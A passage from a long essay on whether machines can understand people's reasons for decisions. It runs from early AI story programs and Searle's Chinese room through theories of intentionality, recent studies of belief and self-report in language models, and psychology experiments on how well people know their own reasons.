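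A program could also pick the wrong script. FRUMP, another Yale program, summarised news reports. It read a headline about the Pope's death shaking the western hemisphere and concluded that there had been an earthquake there and that the Pope had died. Human memory did not fit the theory very well either. Bower and colleagues found that people confuse stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor, which is hard to explain if each kind of visit has its own script. Schank took this as a serious objection and started to work on a theory with more general units of memory.

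Robert Wilensky's program PAM, introduced in his paper *PAM - A Program That Infers Intentions* (1977), dealt with goals and plans. In its simplest form, the program looked for a stored plan that a character's action could be part of, and then for a goal that the plan would serve. If a hungry woman picks up a restaurant guide, for example, she is finding out where a restaurant is so that she can go there and eat.

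One of Wilensky's stories in the Canadian Society's 1980 proceedings has three sentences. John wanted to win a stock-car race. Bill also wanted to win it. Before the race, John cut Bill's ignition wire.

In rough outline, PAM infers a goal for each man from the first two sentences, and the goals compete because only one man can win. The third sentence describes an action whose known result is that Bill's car will not start. The simple method would find no way of winning races that includes cutting a wire, because damaging somebody else's car does not make John's any faster. Wilensky reported that this method fails in stories where goals interact, so he gave PAM further knowledge about such cases, including that a competitor may try to remove something his rival's plan requires. Bill's plan requires a car that starts, so PAM can match John's action to this knowledge. When asked why John broke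 an ignition wire, PAM answers that he was trying to prevent Bill from racing.

The answer is correct, but a small change to the story would make it doubtful. If John had just noticed that Bill's brakes do not work, and Bill wouldn't listen to him, John might be cutting the wire to save Bill's life. A program with no stored plan of that kind cannot use the new information and still explains the action by rivalry. If such a plan is stored, both explanations fit, and the program needs some way to decide which goal John acted on. Davidson had raised this difficulty, and matching actions to plans does not solve it.

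In one of Wilensky's own examples, the evidence is just as thin. Wilma wants to have an abortion, she is a Catholic, and she goes to an adoption agency. PAM inferred that she had given up on the abortion because it meant less to her than her religious beliefs. That may be right, but she may also have found out that it was too late for an abortion. The program found a motive that would explain her visit and treated it as her motivating reason.

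### ELIZA and Weizenbaum's case against machine judgment

A much simpler program had already shown how little a conversation about reasons requires. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, each of which had patterns for taking the sentence apart and templates for a reply. In its best-known role, as a psychotherapist, ELIZA could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by keeping the verb and swapping the pronouns. One of the keywords was "because", so a user who gave a reason using that word could get the reply "Is that the real reason?", even though ELIZA had no information about the reason.

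The reaction to the program alarmed Weizenbaum. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and some psychiatrists thought automatic therapy might be on its way. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers can calculate but that people should not ask them to judge, least of all in a court or a psychiatrist's office. His claim about what computers can do needs different support from his moral claim about how people should use them.

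Weizenbaum claimed that a computer cannot understand people in the way they understand one another. He thought human understanding depends on having a body, growing up among other people and needing them. He allowed that computers might become intelligent in some sense, but expected their intelligence to remain alien to human concerns. His view is close to what Dilthey wrote in 1894 about understanding with all the powers of the mind. However, ELIZA is poor evidence for Weizenbaum's claim. People who confide in a program that contains only keyword rules are evidently bad at judging whether they are being understood, but this does not limit what a better program could do.

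Weizenbaum's moral claim was that people should keep certain decisions for themselves even if a computer could make them. He granted that computers could produce legal and psychiatric decisions, some of which might be correct, but he thought they would always rest on grounds that no human being should accept. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and Weizenbaum considered even the question obscene.

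If a program could always identify the loan officer's motivating reason and assess applications better than he does, Weizenbaum's claim about capacity would be hard to defend. The moral claim could still hold, because the baker might have a right to a decision from somebody who has to answer for it. Kissinger's remark concerns only what machines know, so the moral claim does not support it. Weizenbaum did not fully separate the two claims, since whether a computer's grounds are acceptable depends partly on what it can take into account.

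### The Chinese room

Weizenbaum had no strict argument that a program cannot understand, but four years later John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, offered one. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) addressed Schank's restaurant stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, human readers answer no for the first story and yes for the second, though neither story includes this detail. Schank's program, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies as SAM, could give the same answers. Searle accepted this but objected to two further claims, which he attributed to supporters of "strong AI" and not necessarily to Schank: that the program literally understands the story,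 and that it explains how people understand stories.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he can identify symbols by their shapes and hand out other symbols in response. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands out answers, but he does not know this. If the rules are good enough, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. Someone could ask him in Chinese why the man in the story stormed out, and he would hand back the Chinese for "because his hamburger was burned" without knowing that the story has a man in it.

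Set-ups of this kind were not entirely new. An encyclopedia entry, *Chinese room*, mentions a 1961 short story by Anatoly Dneprov in which a stadium full of people carry out a program that translates a sentence of Portuguese, a language none of them knows. Searle turned his version into an argument, which has five steps:

1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape alone.
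2. A person who understands no Chinese could follow any such program for answering questions in Chinese, and would still understand no Chinese.
3. Following the program is therefore not sufficient for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
5. The computer therefore does not understand Chinese just because it runs the program.

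Since the argument doesn't depend on Chinese or on the details of the program, Searle concluded that no program is sufficient by itself for intentionality. He held that a computer's symbols are about hamburgers only for the people who write the program and read its output. In a 1990 Scientific American article, he argued more briefly that programs are syntactic, dealing only with the form of symbols, that minds have contents, and that form is not sufficient for content.

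Searle's 1980 article concluded that a device cannot understand solely because it runs the right program. This is narrower than the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which says the argument was meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. Searle wrote that machines can obviously think, because human beings are machines of a kind. He also allowed that an artificial device could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he left it to science to find out which materials have them. His argument gives no reason to expect a program's answers to be wrong. It supports the claim about machines, but not the claim about data or the claim about method.

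### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Searle had tried the example on AI researchers before he published it, and the article includes his answers to their objections. At Berkeley he heard the systems reply, that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised all of it and worked outdoors, the system would be part of him, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle also objected that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would have to understand too.

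Step 4 is the weak point. The computer corresponds to the whole room, and the man corresponds only to its processor. Having the man memorise the rules is meant to close this gap, but it does so only if nothing inside him can understand Chinese unless he does. A man who could discuss the burned hamburger in fluent Chinese but say nothing about it in English would be a very strange case, and asking him in English might not settle what was going on in him. Searle insisted that the Chinese-speaking part would know only which squiggle follows which, but that is the point in dispute. He was right, though, that the reply offers no evidence of understanding except good answers.

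The robot reply, from Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected with real hamburgers. Searle first pointed out that this gives up the idea that understanding is only symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the legs, but he would not know this because he would see only symbols.

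This argument works against the view that the camera gives the man extra information. It is much less convincing against the view that a symbol is about hamburgers because hamburgers regularly cause it and it guides behaviour towards them. On that view, the connection can exist without the man knowing about it, just as a nerve cell does not have to know what it responds to. Rival theories of intentionality still differ on whether such a connection is enough for intentionality.

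Researchers at Berkeley and MIT also suggested a program that simulates every nerve-cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. They argued that if the program does not understand the story, it is hard to see why she does. Searle replied by imagining a man who operates a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in her brain. The man turns the valves according to the rules, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle found it absurd to credit the man and the pipes with understanding. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

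Some simulations do produce the real thing, however. A computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill produces a real total. If understanding consists in how brain cells affect one another, the right simulation might have it, but it would not if understanding also depends on what the cells are made of. Searle believed that the physical properties matter, and compared intentionality with lactation and photosynthesis, but he did not identify which property makes the difference.

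The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to Searle's reliance on intuition. In *Could a Machine Think?*, published alongside Searle's article in Scientific American in 1990, they imagined a critic of the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic moves a magnet around in a dark room, which produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so he concludes that such waves are not sufficient for light. He is wrong because the waves from his magnet are far outside the range that people can see. The Churchlands argued that a man with a rule book may be an equally misleading example of what symbol manipulation can do. Searle replied that light has a physical explanation, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers of their own. However, a computer running a program is also a physical object with causes and effects.

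Few people dispute that the man in the room understands no Chinese. Critics dispute whether it follows that the whole system understands none, and whether a system that works by rules about shapes must lack any meaning. Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a human being in a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to assume that it had intentionality. He would give up that assumption only on learning that a formal program accounted for the behaviour, but giving it up for that reason is justified only if his argument already works.

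### From hand-written rules to trained networks

Nobody writes scripts or plans for a language model. It learns from text that includes many stories about people who sabotage their rivals and people who stop a friend from driving, so it can take Bill's broken brakes into account even if no programmer thought of them. Goals in stories still remained difficult for a long time. *Examining Participant-specific Goals for a Deeper Understanding of Complex Events* (2024) found that the large language models of the time captured some of what characters were trying to achieve but had trouble with the intent behind coordinated actions, even when their training text had included the material from which the researchers took the goals. Smaller models did better than larger ones after training on this task.

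A network also lacks the tree of goals that made SHRDLU's answers reliable. Its adjustable numbers are not labelled as goals, so a reason it writes for something it did may not be the reason that produced the action.

Searle's argument applies to trained networks with little change. A trained network converts numbers into other numbers by multiplication, addition and a few other fixed operations. In principle, a person with a pencil and a complete list of the network's settings could do the same without learning any Chinese. The rules now refer to numbers instead of the shapes of characters, but they are just as formal. In 1990, Searle adapted his example by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit. The Churchlands repeated the systems reply, answering that no single nerve cell understands Chinese either.

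Scale makes the intuition behind Searle's Chinese room less trustworthy. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one piece of a word. A person doing one operation per second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years. Searle's argument does not depend on speed, but nobody has a reliable sense of what a process of that size would or would not understand.

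Training is also relevant to the robot reply. Schank's programmers decided what SAM's symbols stood for, whereas a language model's settings depend on what people wrote after ordering, eating and complaining about real hamburgers. Hamburgers therefore have an indirect causal effect on how the model uses the word. Critics have since argued that text alone cannot convey meaning this way. Settling that question would require knowing what makes any state of a brain or computer be about something, and in 1980 the proposed answers differed widely. McCarthy had written in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this implication was enough to show that a theory was false.

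## Theories of intentionality and of understanding why, 1971–2026

McCarthy and Searle disagreed about thermostats because they disagreed about what it takes to have a belief. Philosophers have developed several rival theories of belief since the 1970s, and since the end of the twentieth century others have asked what understanding requires beyond true belief. Both questions matter for a machine that explains a person's decision, and the refused loan can serve as a test case for both.

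Suppose the bank gives a language model the baker's file and a message in which the loan officer complained to a colleague that bakeries earn nothing in the summer. A manager asks the model why the officer refused the loan. It answers that he expected the baker's sales to fall and thought she would miss her August payment. This answer is true and gives his motivating reason. The theories differ on whether the model has had a thought about the officer at all and, if so, whether it understands why he refused.

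### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) described three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, someone calculates the move from the state of the circuits. From the design stance, someone who knows the program predicts the move by assuming the program will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, an opponent treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and has beliefs about the board, and works out the best move for such a player. Only the intentional stance is practical against a good program.

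Dennett later argued, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that a system believes whatever the most successful interpretation of this kind attributes to it, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. On this view, a thermostat has one or two very simple beliefs and a person has a great many. Dennett denied that this made beliefs a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order for shares. Unless they noticed that he could have placed the same order with different movements, they would miss a real pattern that is obvious to anyone who credits him with wanting the shares.

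On this theory, one correct answer about the loan shows very little. The model believes that the officer was worried about August if attributing this belief to it predicts its answers to many other questions. For example, it should predict that he would approve a loan to a bakery with steady summer sales, and it should disagree with a colleague who thinks the collateral was the reason. If it does so reliably, Dennett would say that nothing more is needed for it to have the belief.

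The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and that such a machine would have no thoughts. No table of that size could exist, so the argument does not count against any actual system. But it does suggest that how a system produces its answers matters, as well as the answers themselves.

### Two tests for beliefs in language models

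In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned a criterion much like Dennett's into a measurement. They tested whether one number per case, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case.

They used three kinds of case. In the first, a model decided whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Nine models each received 500 cases of each kind and gave sixteen answers per case: a numerical probability, two rougher ratings of likelihood and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. Some decisions were bets. A bet that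 wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above one third. The threshold is the same when the prompt makes missing the werewolf twice as bad as accusing an innocent player.

Smolin and Wilder linked the belief z, a number between 0 and 1, to each yes-or-no decision j by the formula

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

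where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more probable. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing.

They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. With the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50 per cent, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions depended more on whether the prompt described a bet or a threshold. Adding a second number per case brought no detectable improvement.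 For the best models, the probability they gave when asked captured more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

By Dennett's standard, this is good evidence that the best models have beliefs about such cases. But the standard is not very demanding, since a simple formula that computed a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, and used it for all sixteen answers, would also pass. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

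They also found that a model's belief depends partly on what it has just written. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. A model's beliefs about why the officer refused the loan could therefore differ from one conversation to the next.

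The study concerns the models' own states, not their grasp of people, and even the Werewolf players were AI models. It measured whether a model's answers were consistent, and a model could be consistently wrong about who the werewolf is. The method could also be applied to the loan. An investigator could ask a model in sixteen ways whether the summer trade was behind the refusal and check whether one degree of belief explains the answers. If it does, that would show that the model has a stable belief about the officer's reason, but not that the belief is true.

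In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni investigated whether models can report what drives their own choices. In some problems, a model chose which of two drugs would give patients the best outcome over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was better in every respect. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most in its choice. Other problems had the same structure but concerned public policies or software. They tested four small models, each with and without extended reasoning.

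For each model and theme, they fitted a formula to the choices in 400 problems:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

Here d_f is the difference between options A and B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. Freedman and Toni used the formula to predict the models' choices in 100 new problems and counted the attribute that contributed most to each predicted choice as its driver. The predictions matched the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time, but the attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

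The 61 per cent is hard to interpret by itself. If a model chooses the option that the formula did not predict, any sensible reason it gives counts as a mismatch, because the reason supports the chosen option and not the predicted one. When the formula predicted the choice correctly, agreement may have been as high as three quarters. But at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so even a guess among these would often match.

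Clearer evidence comes from 314 cases in which the attribute a model named differed from the one that best explained its choice. Removing information about the named attribute changed the choice in 36.0 per cent of these cases, whereas removing information about the other changed it in 59.2 per cent. In these cases, a formula fitted only to past choices often identified what influenced the model's choice better than the model's own statement did.

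Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have only weak, local beliefs, which they call superficial. They tested the models on artificial problems, and larger models may do better, since Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more coherent. This study, too, concerns a model's own states. A model that misreports why it chose a drug might still be right about why a loan officer refused a bakery, just as some people judge others better than themselves.

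### Dretske and Millikan on function

The American philosophers Fred Dretske (1932–2013) and Ruth Millikan (born 1933) tried to explain the content of a state by its history. On Dretske's account, representation starts with indication, as when smoke indicates fire or the rings in a tree trunk indicate its age. But indication alone cannot explain beliefs, because beliefs can be false. Smoke from a machine in a theatre does not indicate a fire, so it cannot indicate one falsely.

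Dretske's solution, developed most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left, so a stuck gauge misrepresents the amount. The gauge gets its function from engineers, but Dretske thought a brain state could get one through learning. One of his examples is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. From then on, the brain state that indicates monarchs makes the bird avoid them, and it acquired this influence because it indicates monarchs. When a harmless butterfly with similar markings sets off the same state, the bird misrepresents it as a monarch.

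Training a language model partly resembles the bird's learning, because it strengthens internal states that help predict text. Suppose one of these states becomes active in passages about lenders who fear a default, and training has strengthened its effects because such passages tend to continue in certain ways. Dretske's theory then allows that the state represents a lender's fear. But the state may only have the function of indicating the words people use when they write about worried lenders. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at flies and at small dark pellets, so it is unclear whether a state in the frog's brain represents flies or just small dark moving things.

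In most passages about lenders, the words match the fear behind them, so the difference between the two is unimportant. They differ when an officer writes "insufficient collateral" but was really worried about August. If training never made it useful to distinguish the stated reason from the motivating one, it is hard to see how the model could have a state with the function of indicating the motivating reason.

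In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan shifted attention to the users of a signal. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, so a slap can be a poor indicator of danger. According to Millikan, it still means danger because diving has helped beavers survive only when danger was present, and that benefit explains why they still respond to the signal. On her account, a state represents the condition that must hold for its users to do their job in the normal way.

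In a language model, the later stages of the network use the internal states formed earlier, and their first job is to produce the next piece of text. They can often do this even when a state doesn't match anybody's actual reason. But near the end of a detective story, the next words may state the murderer's motive, and a state that has kept track of the clues helps to predict them. In the second stage of training, the job is to produce answers that people prefer, and people may well prefer a plausible but false reason. If developers instead trained a model on decisions whose reasons they had established independently, and rewarded only correct answers, the case that its states represent people's reasons would be much stronger on Millikan's theory. So for both philosophers, whether the model's answer about the loan expresses a thought about the officer depends on details of its training that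 the answer does not reveal.

In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact physical copy of him. On Millikan's theory, the copy would have no beliefs, because none of its states has a history that gives it a function. Likewise, if somebody generated billions of random numbers that happened to match the settings of a trained language model, only the trained model would have thoughts about the loan officer, even though both would give the same answers. Millikan accepts this consequence. Anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to prefer a theory like Dennett's.

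### Original and derived intentionality

Searle rejected all these theories because he thought they missed a difference between original and derived intentionality. The sentence "The officer was worried about August" is about the officer only because speakers of English use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle held that a person's thought about the officer needs no interpretation to be about the officer. He called this kind of intentionality intrinsic, though many other writers call it original. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he added a merely figurative kind, as when people call a dry lawn thirsty without supposing that it wants anything.

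Searle therefore reaches the same conclusion about the language model as he did about the Chinese room. The model's answer is about the officer only for the people who read it. In his view, saying that the model itself believes something is a figure of speech, like calling a lawn thirsty, even if it helps people predict what the model will write.

Searle has a good argument that some intentionality must be original. If every symbol got its meaning from somebody's thoughts, and those thoughts got theirs from something else with a meaning, the explanation would never end. But this leaves open where original intentionality comes from. Dretske and Millikan proposed that it comes from learning or natural selection, neither of which involves anyone who already has thoughts. If they are right, training might produce it in AI systems too.

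Dennett questioned whether even people have original intentionality in Searle's sense. He described an American vending machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Its owner moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight. Once the machine has done its new job for a while, the state means "quarter-balboa" instead of "quarter", although nothing inside the machine has changed. In Dennett's view, human brain states also get their meaning from the jobs they do, and evolution gave them those jobs. Searle replied that people plainly know what they are thinking about, whatever their ancestors needed. However, that knowledge is equally compatible with the view that their thoughts get their content from evolution and learning.

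### Hills on understanding why

Even if the model has a true belief about the officer's reason, it may not understand why he refused. The British philosopher Alison Hills distinguished knowing why from understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes one of her examples, in which someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how owing that help makes giving right.

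What such a person lacks, according to Hills, is cognitive control over the connection. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she listed six abilities that it involves. Applied to the loan officer, they are the ability to:

- follow somebody else's explanation of the refusal
- explain the refusal in one's own words
- conclude from his expectations about the baker's summer sales that he would probably refuse
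- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a florist who earns little in January and has a payment due then
- give the right reason when told only that he refused the baker
- give the right reason for a similar decision, such as the refusal of a loan to an ice-cream seller

Understanding requires a correct explanation. Somebody who could do all this with the officer's story about collateral would still not understand why he refused, because the story is a rationalisation.

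The list doesn't mention consciousness or feeling, so the model could pass. Repeating the message about bakeries would prove little. The questions about the florist and the ice-cream seller are more revealing because their answers are not in the file, so the model has to apply the officer's reasoning to new facts.

Some philosophers think Hills's list makes understanding seem more special than it is. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are ordinary ones that scientists use whenever they test a hypothesis. If he is right, a machine that knows the officer's reason on good evidence is closer to understanding it than it would be on Hills's account. A list of abilities also has a practical advantage over an impression of understanding, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia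 of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground when they don't.

A more serious problem is that somebody could have all six of Hills's abilities and still miss the person's own reasons. In an example from *Being Understood* (Dishaw 2024), Ava tells her partner Mia that she is giving up her job of twenty years because it is dull and makes no difference to the world. Mia replies that people of Ava's age are often dissatisfied and feel a need for change. Mia might know so much about midlife crises that she could say correctly what Ava would have done at another age, or after only ten years in the job. She would understand some causes of the decision, but Ava could fairly complain that Mia had not understood her. Similarly, an analyst who could predict the loan officer's refusals from the time of day would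 understand how his tiredness affected them without knowing that he was worried about August. A test of Hills's abilities would cover the officer's motivating reason only if the examiner asked about that reason specifically.

### Seeing the appeal of a reason

The American philosopher Stephen Grimm argued in another article of 2016 that understanding people can involve something beyond any such list. Anscombe had remarked in *Intention* that if someone says he wants a saucer of mud, others will ask what he wants it for or what is good about it, and cannot make sense of the wish without an answer. *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) quotes Grimm's use of the example. Grimm wrote that he might simulate a collector of such saucers and predict what the collector would do, "but still feel perplexed by the whole project". He would stop being perplexed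 only if he saw the goal as worth desiring.

Grimm (2016), in *Why Study History?*, finds that historical understanding closely resembles scientific understanding. His point about the mud is that we can grasp how someone's beliefs, desires and actions depend on one another without grasping what is attractive about the goal.

The philosopher Olivia Bailey defends a related view about emotions. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), she defines humane understanding as directly apprehending that another person's emotion is intelligible. She argues that it comes only from empathy, by which she means taking up someone's perspective in imagination and with feeling. To understand the officer's worry in this way, the manager would have to imagine approving loan after loan and watching some fail, until the worry seemed a fitting response. A model without emotions could not do this,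 whatever it wrote about August.

Grimm's requirement seems too strong if it means one must agree with a person's reasons. Dishaw objects that it would then be impossible to understand political opponents whose values one rejects. People do not always endorse their own reasons either. In his example, a young scholar has concluded that she should spend June with her family but keeps hesitating because of the work she could get done. She doesn't think the work justifies her hesitation, so others can understand her without thinking so.

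Dishaw proposes a weaker condition, that one sees the person's motivating reason as justifying without necessarily believing that it is. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, an older colleague who no longer cares much about professional success can remember how important it once looked and see the scholar's reason in that light.

Morales-Carbonell doubts that seeing the appeal of a goal is usually a separate kind of understanding. People can work out that someone finds chocolate desirable from what he has eaten before, from what similar people like, or by imagining him being offered chocolate. All three methods involve grasping how desires depend on people and circumstances, which Grimm counted as the ordinary kind of understanding. A language model could use at least the first two. The one exception Morales-Carbonell allows is that someone who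 imagines another person's position may begin to want what that person wants, which is more than grasping how desires work.

### Whether a reason has to exert a pull

The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) expressed the strongest version of this doubt in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979). He wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that to follow a story about guilt or self-respect, readers must care about who they are. On this view, the model can write that the officer was afraid of a default, but it cannot grasp what there was to fear, because nothing matters to it.

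People often understand the reason for a decision without feeling its pull at the time. Somebody who has never smoked can see why a smoker leaves a warm party to stand in the rain. A pacifist can follow LeMay's argument for bombing Cuba without being tempted by it, and a detective can work out that a nephew poisoned his uncle for the inheritance without wanting the money. These people can also answer Hills's kind of question. For example, the non-smoker will expect the smoker to stay inside if the host allows smoking there.

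Having once felt the pull does not seem necessary either. Dishaw's older colleague draws on memory, but the non-smoker has no memory of craving a cigarette. She may still have craved something else, such as sleep or sugar, and a defender of Haugeland can say that she understands the smoker by analogy. The requirement then becomes having wanted something at some time. Human examples can neither refute nor support this version, because every adult has wanted something, which leaves nobody without wants to compare them with.

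Feeling may also matter as a source of evidence about reasons rather than as part of grasping them. A manager who has lost money on a bad loan can quickly guess what the officer was afraid of, and perhaps how strongly. A language model must rely on what other people have written about debts and defaults. If this is a poorer source, the model's answers should be worse. It might correctly say that the officer feared a default but badly misjudge whether the fear would have outweighed his sympathy for an old friend. Questions that change the details of the case could reveal such errors. If even difficult questions revealed none, the remaining objection would be that the model does not feel what the officer felt, and few people claim that it does.

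A correct answer can still be missing something. Ava wants Mia to see her decision as she sees it herself, and a perfect list of her reasons from a machine that cared about nothing would not comfort her. The manager who asks about the loan wants to know the officer's actual reason and to predict reliably what the officer will do with the next application. The remark attributed to Kissinger is about knowing why people decided as they did, which is much closer to what the manager wants than to what Ava wants.

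## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons, 1977–2025

The manager could ask the loan officer why the bank refused the baker, but the answer would settle the matter only if the officer knows. People who complain that AI "doesn't know why we made the decisions we made" seem to assume that the decision-makers do know. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people know their own reasons. The early experiments found poor self-knowledge, but some recent ones found much better self-knowledge.

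### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, described a study presented as a consumer survey in a shop. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect while trying, without success, to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

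In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Nisbett and Wilson had chosen some of the pairs to make a particular answer more likely later. For example, they expected "ocean–moon" to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

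People also claimed influences that did not exist. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving.

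Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how the responses came about. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. On this account, people are often right about why they responded as they did, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

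To test the idea, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, had women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who had not seen the file predicted how such details would influence their own judgments. The women's reports on how they judged intelligence agreed almost perfectly with the actual effects (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but so did the outsiders' predictions (0.98). The women's reports on how much they liked the applicant did not match the actual effects (−0.31), and the outsiders' predictions were about as inaccurate.

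Each correlation in this comparison depends on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. Averaging also hides any knowledge an individual reader had of her own unusual reactions. Other psychologists soon reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

The other experiments also have limits, and Nisbett and Wilson pointed out several of them. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. If a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the people who give that answer would have given it anyway. For some of them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the correct explanation.

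The stocking survey is also weaker evidence about motivating reasons than it appears. Suppose a shopper says that she chose the last pair because the knit seemed finer. She is wrong about the knit, and the position of the stockings may have made it seem finer. But she may be right that she acted on that consideration. The position would then be a cause of her decision but not her motivating reason, like the loan officer's tiredness. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking survey, similarly objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. However, the survey does not show that the shopper's report is correct. She may have picked up the last pair without thinking about the knit and come up with that reason when the interviewer asked.

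### Reasons for choices people did not make

More direct evidence that people invent reasons comes from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to relieve severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. An experimenter can send a picture to only one half by showing it far enough to one side.

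The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed the left half of one patient's brain a chicken claw and the right half a snow scene. When asked to choose related pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, which went with the snow, with his left. Gazzaniga asked him why. The left half of the brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, so an accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know". Instead, according to *Creative brains*, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half contains an "interpreter", which fits whatever information it has into an explanation.

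The case shows that a person can give a sensible, fluent reason without access to the real one. It is less clear how far this applies to people with intact brains, whose speech and actions do not normally depend on separate sources of information. Even in split-brain patients, the separation is incomplete. *Visual integration across fixation* notes growing evidence that they can detect and locate objects anywhere in their field of view, and report them in words or with either hand.

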